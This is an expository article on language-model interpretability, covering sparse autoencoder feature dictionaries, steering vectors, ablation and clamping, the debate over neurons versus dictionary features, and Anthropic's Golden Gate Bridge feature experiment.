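# From Sparse Autoencoder Feature Dictionaries to Causal Interventions on Concepts in Language Models

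## Activations, features and the ways to intervene on them

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers it computes internally, as well as from its inputs and outputs. In language models, some of these numbers vary with recognisable concepts, such as a place, a language, the mood of a sentence or a tendency to refuse a request. Researchers can look for the numerical pattern that accompanies a concept, and can alter that pattern while the model runs to see how the text changes. Between 2023 and 2026, much of the field's effort shifted from cataloguing such patterns towards altering them.

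### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building a reply one token at a time.

Almost all such models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same structure. The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token. In every layer, an attention module then carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the list at each position separately. Information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At "bar", the model cannot tell which kind of bar is meant, because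 the deciding words come later. So it matters at which token a researcher takes a measurement.

Most later work relies on a picture from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has one running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that list and adds its result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

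h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_{ℓ−1} is the stream from the layer below, Attn_ℓ is what the attention module adds to it, and h′_ℓ is their sum. MLP_ℓ is what the MLP computes from h′_ℓ and adds to the stream. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. After the last layer, a matrix converts the activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

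Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays until a later layer cancels it. Anything a researcher adds stays in the same way, which makes the interventions below possible. At each token, the stream is a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model used in some early steering experiments, has 1,600.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

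A neuron here is a single number inside an MLP. It is an obvious unit to study, and arguably a natural one, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Vision researchers had found neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the same neuron may be active on the name of a city in one text, a date in another and program code in a third. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. An observer learns little from seeing that it is active, and switching it off may disturb everything it takes part in. The residual stream has no neurons, and none of its individual entries has a special status, because one could rotate its axes and adjust the surrounding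 weights to match without changing what the model computes.

The field's working answer is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the numbers of an activation. Under this linear representation hypothesis an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where φᵢ is the direction for concept i and αᵢ is how strongly that concept is present at this token. To estimate the strength, one takes the projection: multiply the activation and the direction entry by entry, and add up the products. The idea is older than transformers. In word vectors from 2013, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

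It is still an open question how much of this is true. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) separates a weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are represented linearly, from a strong form, that all of them are. It counts the success of steering and of simple classifiers as support for the weak form, and cites work showing that the strong form is false for some models. An experiment on a single concept requires only that that concept be represented linearly.

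Another difficulty is that a language model presumably handles many more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, and a space with n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that the network stores the extra concepts by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to represent five artificial features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

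Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. The reading on the two farther directions is negative, and the network's nonlinearity can filter it out. The interference is tolerable when features are sparse, because two of them seldom occur together. More dimensions also help, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

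Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has no more features than neurons, and that methods based on superposition can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. A dictionary of interpretable features is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

### Two ways to find a direction

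If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, one might recover the set from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that attempts this. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The input h is an activation with d numbers. The encoder turns it into z, a list of m feature activations, where m is much larger than d. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec. The function σ is nonlinear; in the simplest case it replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or positive. The output ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. Each column of W_dec contains d numbers and belongs to one feature. The decoder adds these columns together, each in proportion to its feature's activation. To steer with a feature, researchers use its column as the direction.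 Together, the columns form the dictionary. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dictionary of 131,072 features for a single layer of Google's Gemma 2 model.

Training minimises a loss, averaged over activations from a large body of text:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared reconstruction error. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations, and the constant λ sets the weight of this sum. The sum is used in place of the number of active features, which gives no useful gradient for training because it doesn't respond to small adjustments. However, the network could reduce the sum without using fewer features, by making every entry of z tiny and lengthening the columns of W_dec to compensate. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each column at 1.

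The penalty in the loss pushes the autoencoder to record features at less than their true strength, a flaw that researchers call shrinkage. For example, let h = (2, 1, 0), with two active features whose directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and no offset. Feature activations of 2 and 0.6 give the reconstruction (2, 0.36, 0.48), with a squared error of 0.64. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.26, so the loss is 0.90. Lowering both activations by 0.05 raises the error to 0.645 but cuts the penalty to 0.25, so the loss falls to 0.895. Later designs avoid shrinkage, for instance by keeping the k largest activations at full size and dropping the penalty from the loss.

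SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly, and in big models the error can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

SAE features also don't come with names. Researchers name them afterwards, based on the texts on which a feature is most active or on its logit effect, meaning the output tokens that its direction makes more or less likely when it acts directly on the final scores.

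The other recipe starts from the name. A researcher collects texts with a concept and matched texts without it, runs the model on both, and subtracts:

v = (average h on texts with the concept) − (average h on texts without it)

This is the difference-in-means vector, which keeps only what differs on average between the two groups. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that a single pair of prompts can be enough by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". The method's weakness is that the chosen texts may differ in more than the concept. If the flattering examples also happen to be longer than the plain ones, v is partly a direction for length. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect the concept from activations, has the same weakness, and its weights can also serve as a direction.

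A difference-in-means vector can capture only a concept the researcher chose to look for. An SAE may find concepts nobody was looking for, but may lack the one a researcher needs. In work that Sharkey and colleagues cite, SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one.

### Changing an activation, with numbers

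The direction v = (0, 0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so the projection of the same activation, h = (2, 1, 0), on v is 2×0 + 1×0.6 + 0×0.8 = 0.6. Three interventions are common.

| Intervention | Calculation | New activation | New projection on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (2, 1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Add 5v | h + 5v | (2, 4, 4) | 5.6 |
| Ablate v | h − 0.6v | (2, 0.64, −0.48) | 0 |
| Set the projection to 3 | h + (3 − 0.6)v | (2, 2.44, 1.92) | 3 |

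In most of the literature, steering means adding a multiple of a direction v to the activation. Ablation subtracts the activation's component along v. Setting the projection replaces the size of that component with a chosen value. Clamping an SAE feature is similar, but it fixes the feature's own activation instead of the projection onto v.

A second token shows how adding differs from setting. Suppose its activation is (2, 5, 1), with a projection of 3.8. Adding 5v raises its projection to 8.8 and the original token's to 5.6, which preserves the difference between them. Setting the projection to 3 removes that difference and weakens the concept in the second token, whose projection falls from 3.8. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), a major limitation of plain addition is that it does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so the coefficient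 alone does not determine the outcome.

Overlap between directions also matters here. Suppose another concept has the direction w = (0, 1, 0). Adding 5v raises the projection of h on w from 1 to 4, although the intervention was not meant to change that concept. In a real model most overlaps are much smaller, but an intervention can affect far more concepts.

Whether a coefficient of 5 is large depends on the size of the activation. The length, or norm, of h is √5, about 2.24, so 5v is more than twice as long as h. Raw coefficients from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Turner and colleagues usually searched coefficients between 3 and 20, which multiplied unscaled differences between activations, while Jørgensen and Hansen tried feature values from 100 to 575. Stating the strength as a fraction of the average residual-stream norm at the chosen layer is clearer. If that average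 is 2.24 and the fraction is 0.1, we add 0.224v, and h becomes roughly (2, 1.13, 0.18). A negative fraction pushes h away from the concept. Using fractions makes the size of a push comparable across layers and models, though the same fraction can still have quite different effects in each.

### What reading, adding and ablating can each show

Reading a direction, by projection or with a probe, shows that a concept and a pattern are correlated, but the model may make no use of the pattern. In a study by Tan and colleagues, features that detected concepts almost equally well differed a good deal in their effect on the model's output. AI agents searched the Gemma 2 dictionary for features matching 20 concepts, and their choices were compared with features picked by human experts. On separating texts with the concept from texts without it, where 100 is perfect, the best agent scored 92.91 and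 the experts 98.92. For steering, an AI judge rated how strongly the output expressed the concept on a scale from 0 to 4. The experts' features raised the rating by about 2.3 points over the stronger of two controls, and the best agent's by about 1.3.

Adding a direction to a model's activations shows that the direction can produce an effect. When Turner and colleagues added a "weddings" vector to GPT-2-XL at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of completions mentioned weddings, against about 2 per cent without it. This is causal evidence, at least for the prompts they tried, but it does not show that the model uses this direction when it writes about weddings without the added vector. Barez and colleagues also note that adding a direction may affect several features at once, or work through pathways that have little to do with the behaviour's normal mechanism.

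Testing whether a model relied on a direction requires removing, or ablating, it. Barez and colleagues score this reliance as necessity, which is 1 minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, but only 18 after a refusal direction is removed. The necessity score is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8, so most of the behaviour depended on that direction. A score near zero is harder to interpret because transformers often carry the same information along several routes. The model may have used the direction before ablation, with another route taking over afterwards.

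Both kinds of intervention need a comparison with random directions, because any large enough disturbance changes a model's output, and some of the changes will look meaningful to a person who expects them to. The standard control is a random direction of the same length at the same layer. In 1,600 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 1/√1600, or 0.025, with any given concept, so it disturbs the model by the same amount while barely changing the concept. The drop to 18 refusals out of 90 can be attributed to the refusal direction if ablating random directions leaves 88, but if that also leaves 18, the experiment shows only that the model is easily disrupted. Interpreting a direction from its most activating examples requires similar caution, since Sharkey and colleagues note that these examples often suggest a plausible story even for an arbitrary direction.

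To find out what else a concept vector changes, one has to measure behaviour that should stay the same, because tests with random directions do not reveal this. Turner and colleagues ran 29,774 factual sentences with and without the wedding vector and found a negligible change in how often the right answer was among the model's top guesses. In their sentiment experiment with Meta's OPT model, steering raised the share of negative film reviews that continued positively from 0.445 to 0.564. It also raised a measure of disfluency from 9.4 to 21, which an evaluation that counted only positive continuations would have missed.

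### Steering vectors in 2023

Steering with simple vectors developed separately from sparse autoencoders. Researchers had already steered language models with vectors found by running an optimisation for each new target, and in 2023 researchers began computing the vectors directly by subtraction. Turner and colleagues published their method that August. Li and colleagues had independently developed a similar method that acts on selected attention heads to make answers more truthful. Zou and colleagues followed with a family of techniques called "representation engineering".

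In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (December 2023), Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of contrasting pairs to average out the quirks of individual pairs. They also added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas Turner's group had added theirs near the beginning of the text. Much of the later work on personas and emotions uses vectors of this kind. The first sparse autoencoders for language models also date from 2023, including one for a single-layer transformer.

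## The first feature dictionaries, from small models in 2023

In October 2023, Anthropic published the most detailed early study of a feature dictionary, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). It analyzed a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. One of those neurons was polysemantic, responding to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers were looking for monosemantic units, which respond to a single thing and would be easier to understand.

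They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and then recorded its neurons' activity on 40 million passages. Their sparse autoencoders learned from about 8 billion of these recordings, each a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron. A feature in this work is a pattern across neurons, whereas many later dictionaries describe the residual stream. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096, or eight per neuron. The researchers set aside 168 of its features that were never active on 100 million examples and another 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million.

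A one-layer model writes poor text, but its features are easy to check because nothing comes between the MLP and the output. A feature's effect on the logits is approximately its direction multiplied by fixed weights. The autoencoder learns only from the neurons' activations, not from their downstream effects. If a feature that is active on some kind of text also makes that kind of text more likely, the training procedure did not impose that agreement.

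### One feature, test by test

The best-documented feature responds to Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use. To test it, the researchers needed a measure of the concept that did not depend on the feature. They scored each token with

score(s) = log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ]

where s is a short string ending at that token, P(s) is its probability in the training data as a whole, and P(s | Arabic script) is its probability in Arabic-script text. The score is easy to compute because Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard numbering of characters.

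The first test was whether the feature was active only on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25 per cent where the feature was barely active to 98 per cent where its activation exceeded 5. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its activation, so the weakest activations, which are the least reliable, also have the least influence.

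The feature missed some Arabic text. In a random sample, it did not activate on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a second Arabic feature was active on exactly those instances. The tokeniser splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The main feature responds only to the second token, and a third feature responds to the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the main feature and the Arabic score was 0.74.

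The researchers next examined the feature's effect on the model's output. Its logit effect was near zero for most tokens in the vocabulary but strongly positive for a small, separate group of Arabic characters and the fragments that encode them. To see whether this mattered on real text, the researchers ablated the feature throughout a passage. The model gave lower probabilities to the Arabic tokens that followed. In one example, its prediction of a full stop improved, which makes sense for a feature that pushes towards Arabic letters.

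They also ran the intervention in the other direction. They gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" and held the feature at the highest value they had observed. The model continued in Arabic, matching the feature's label. This is fairly strong evidence about the feature's effect, since Arabic is an unlikely continuation of a list of numbers. It is also an early, small instance of clamping, which researchers later applied to much larger models.

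Finally, the researchers checked whether any single neuron already served as an Arabic feature. They searched the 20 most activating examples for every neuron and found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron. The feature's direction combines many neurons. Its coefficients have a magnitude of at least 0.1 for 27 of them, and the three largest by magnitude are negative. The neuron that tracked the feature best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was only a small part of that mixture. Someone studying this model one neuron at a time would probably have missed the Arabic feature.

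Bricken and colleagues ran similar tests on three more features. They also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point and looked for each feature's closest match in the second model.

| Feature | Correlation with the concept's score | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
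| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Base64 encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues attribute its low score in the middle column mostly to the measure used to identify base64 text. That measure also picks up hexadecimal strings, for which the model has a separate feature. The last column suggests that these features are more than accidents of one training run. But all four are hand-picked cases in which a simple rule can recognise the concept. The model also has a feature for text about fantasy games, for which no such rule exists.

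### Ordinary features and ordinary neurons

For a fairer sample, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated features and neurons without knowing which he was looking at. He saw examples from across the whole range of activation, because a neuron that seems to have one clear meaning at its strongest activations often responds to a mix of unrelated things at weaker ones. He scored 412 slices of that range, taken from 162 features and neurons, out of 14. The score depended on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well the examples and the logit effects fitted it. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

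Ratings from one person with a stake in the result are weak evidence, but features also scored higher than neurons in an automated check. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then used the explanation to predict whether that feature or neuron promoted a given token. Its predictions were correct 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

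Readable features might still reflect patterns in the text more than anything the model had learned. As a control, the researchers shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained a dictionary on the scrambled model. Many of the resulting features responded to one particular token, such as "file". The rest were active on odd subsets of recognisable material, such as program code, and the researchers could make little sense of them. Some readable features therefore come from the data alone, but richer ones like the Arabic feature seem to require a trained model.

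It is harder to say how much of the MLP the dictionary captured. Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 21 per cent as much as zeroing them did. Bricken and colleagues describe this as recovering 79 per cent of the loss, and their largest dictionary recovered 94.5 per cent, but they advised caution about these figures. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objected that most papers on sparse autoencoders report loss on a linear scale, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. A commenter there, leogao, added that comparison with zeroing "gives misleadingly big numbers". Deleting a layer is a very weak baseline, so recovering 79 per cent of the loss does not mean that the dictionary explains 79 per cent of the layer.

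### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries add new concepts and also divide some existing concepts among several features. A dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, which was active on every token of a base64 string. A dictionary with 4,096 features had three for base64, and one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

The three base64 features respond to different kinds of base64 text, although they looked redundant at first. One responds more strongly to letters and another to digits. The digit feature promotes much the same tokens as the letter feature, but gives little support to further digits. This is correct because the tokeniser would normally have merged two digits in a row into a single token, so a lone digit suggests that the next character is not a digit. The third feature, which took the researchers longer to explain, responds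 to base64 that encodes ordinary readable text. They had not thought to look for this distinction.

Words split in the same way. The smallest dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem". A larger one has a feature for "the" in writing about machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in gravitation and field theory, which promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". One of the bigger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. The model itself may not distinguish all these contexts. The penalty in the autoencoder's training favours having few features active at once, so the autoencoder may learn a single feature for "the in physics" instead of combining "the" and "physics". Bricken and colleagues thought the fine distinctions were at least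 partly real, because a model that only added the two effects could not make such sharp predictions.

Split features tend to have similar directions, since they cause similar outputs. This changed the researchers' picture of superposition. Earlier toy models had suggested that feature directions push one another apart and are evenly spaced, but these directions were clustered. There may therefore be no correct number of features, since dictionaries with fewer or more features can describe the same structure in less or more detail.

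Splitting complicates interventions. Ablating the small dictionary's only base64 feature removes most of that dictionary's representation of base64. The next dictionary has three base64 features, so if an experimenter ablates one and sees a weak effect, the reason might only be that they missed the other two.

### A causal test in a model with more layers

In a one-layer model every feature sits next to the output, but in a deeper model a feature's effect passes through later layers. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their model's simplicity made it less certain that the results would carry over. They drew some reassurance from a parallel project that used deeper models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a few weeks earlier and was presented at the ICLR conference in 2024.

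Cunningham's group trained autoencoders mainly on the residual stream of two small open Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. By automated scoring, the autoencoder features were easier to explain than neurons or directions from several standard statistical methods. The group then ran a causal test on indirect object identification, a task interpretability researchers already knew well. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the person receiving the drink.

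The test used pairs of prompts that differed in a name, so that the right answers differed too. The researchers ran the 410-million-parameter model on one prompt, set a few feature activations to their values on the other prompt, and measured how close the output came to the other prompt's output. Dictionary features required fewer changes to bring the outputs close than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A few features thus carried much of the information that determined the answer. The experiment covered one narrow task with short, formulaic sentences, and it compared dictionaries with other ways of decomposing the residual stream, so it doesn't show how neurons would have performed.

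Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment, repeated the core of the Bricken study on an open one-layer model. A significant fraction of his features were interpretable too. About 4 per cent of them matched a single neuron well, and 92 per cent were spread over more than ten neurons. However, more than half of his features were active extremely rarely and had almost identical encoder weights, and he could not interpret the direction they shared.

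By the end of 2023, researchers had good evidence that small language models contain interpretable directions that don't match any single neuron, and that changing some of these directions changes the output in ways consistent with their labels. They didn't yet know whether the method would work on models that people use, which depended partly on how much compute it would need. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, for one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have around 20 billion parameters.

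### The return to neurons in 2026

Dictionaries were appealing as long as neurons seemed unsuitable as units of analysis. In 2026 several groups re-examined neurons in newer models and found them more suitable than expected. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. They used neurons to trace circuits, the groups of components that jointly produce a behaviour, and found that the neurons they identified had causal effects on that behaviour.

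The broadest criticism came in October from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its founding examples, some of which were Cammarata's own. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image model, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in spare capacity for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also blames the model's architecture for its last layer, which was notorious for neurons that nobody could interpret. With later architectural improvements, and no change to the model's size or training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for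 all cars, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts that superposition would have predicted.

For language models, he offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can take positive or negative values, and he treats each sign, or pole, separately. About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He attributes much of the apparent mixing to growth by association. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". He calls all this a working hypothesis and says the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many of the weaker activations one examines.

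This explanation fits one of the neurons that Bricken's group could not interpret, which responded to many non-English languages, as a coarse concept in a model with limited capacity. The neuron that responded to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is harder to fit. Bricken and colleagues had also described a cause of mixing that involves neither superposition nor growth by association. They had trained models in which so few neurons were active at once that superposition was impossible, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

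They explained this with a toy case. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and the text contains four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on for only one context, the model can predict that token perfectly but must split its probability evenly among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two contexts, even when they have nothing in common. Cammarata may well be right that polysemantic neurons are poor evidence for superposition, but it doesn't follow that each neuron will respond to only one thing. A model with many more neurons is under less of this pressure, which might partly explain why modern ones look better.

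*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reported measurements in November on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those MLPs raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is an easy contrast. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant function, but the researchers count some as genuinely polysemantic.

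Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by its inputs or by what it contributes. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so its contribution can be simple even if its triggers are varied. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that is active for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but it contributes "John" in both cases. When they judged neurons by their contributions, they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

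That makes a neuron's vector a natural candidate for steering without a dictionary or labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested this on open models and found that neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The John neuron suggests one reason why neurons match trained methods at steering but not at detection. It clearly promotes the output "John", but it is active on both passwords and scripture, so its activation alone doesn't show which one the text contains.

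Dictionaries still have something to offer here. A good feature responds to specific inputs as well as having specific effects on outputs, and the base64 features revealed distinctions that the researchers had not known to look for. Neurons may also give a less compact description than results from a single model suggest. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9 per cent allowance to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the count per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, which is too many for a person to read through, even if each neuron were clear. These counts cover all the neurons a model needs for its predictions, while Arora and colleagues traced those behind particular behaviours, so the two results do not conflict.

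The residual stream, unlike the MLP, has no neurons to analyze instead of dictionary features. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP, where the interference would be too damaging. If that is right, the 2026 results weaken the case for dictionaries of MLP activations, like the one Bricken's group built, but leave the case for residual-stream dictionaries mostly intact.

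## Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge feature

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They had trained dictionaries on residual-stream activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model, which customers were already using. Dictionaries had worked on small models, but nobody knew whether they would work on a large one. Because Claude was an assistant, the experiments could also be richer. Clamping a feature could change the model's advice or its description of itself, whereas in the one-layer model it could switch the output into Arabic.

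### Three dictionaries for the middle layer

The researchers recorded residual stream activations halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer, so training a dictionary on it takes less compute. It also contains the summed output of all earlier layers, so a dictionary can find concepts that the model computes over several layers.

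"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three dictionaries of different sizes. In each, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live features, roughly |
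|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The loss they minimised was a variant of the one used for earlier dictionaries:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the activation, x̂ its reconstruction, fᵢ(x) the activation of feature i, and dᵢ that feature's column in the decoder. The constant λ was 5. Because the penalty included the length of each column, the researchers no longer had to fix that length at 1.

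Training the largest dictionary took too much compute to repeat with many different settings, so Templeton's group first ran smaller trials with different numbers of features and training steps. The lowest loss they could reach with a given amount of compute fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of compute cut it by about the same proportion. The best numbers of features and training steps also grew as power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The group extrapolated these trends, known as scaling laws, to choose the number of steps and the learning rate for the large run. They judged dictionaries by their loss because they had no independent measure of quality and dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features.

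Since the residual stream includes the output of earlier MLP layers, its features might simply duplicate neurons in those layers. The researchers compared a random subset of features in the 1M dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical response, argues that 0.3 is far above chance, because the best match in a simulation with random numbers did not reach 0.02. But features and neurons respond to the same text, so they should correlate more than independent random numbers do. At a correlation of 0.3, a neuron also accounts for only 9 per cent of a feature's variance.

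The method spread quickly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained a 16-million-feature dictionary on OpenAI's GPT-4 with only 7 per cent of features dead. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released open dictionaries for every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* extended the collection to the Gemma 3 models in December 2025, although the team had by then lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

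### How clamping works

To clamp a feature, Templeton and colleagues first encoded and decoded the activation x to get the reconstruction SAE(x), then subtracted this from x to get the reconstruction error. Next, they set one feature to a chosen value c, left the others unchanged and decoded the altered feature values. Finally, they added the error back and ran the remaining layers on the result. They did this at every token in both the user's prompt and the model's reply.

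Suppose that x = (2, 1, 0) and two features are active, one with direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 1.9, and the other with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and activation 0.5. The reconstruction is (1.9, 0.3, 0.4) and the error is (0.1, 0.7, −0.4). Setting the second feature's activation to 5 changes the reconstruction to (1.9, 3, 4). Adding the error back gives (2, 3.7, 3.6).

Without the error, the later layers would receive only the imperfect reconstruction, and the model would get worse even if nobody changed a feature. With the error restored, everything cancels except the change to the chosen feature:

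x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

In the example this is (2, 1, 0) + 4.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8). Clamping therefore adds a direction, with the amount adjusted for how active the feature already was. On most tokens the feature is off, so the amount is c.

The researchers stated c as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the dictionary's training data. They typically tried values between −10× and 10×, including negative values, which the encoder never produces. Getting an interesting result usually took a value outside the range they had observed. They suspected that this was because a feature is normally active together with several related ones, and they were changing only one. At around 100×, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating the same token indefinitely. Most of these experiments therefore put the model into states that ordinary text does not produce, so they are better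 evidence of the effects a direction can have than of its usual effects.

### The bridge, code errors and praise

One feature in the 34M dictionary was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping it to 10× its maximum activation made the model identify itself as the bridge. In an example from Anthropic's summary for general readers, Claude was asked about its physical form. It would normally answer that it is an AI model and has none, but with the feature clamped it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge as its physical form.

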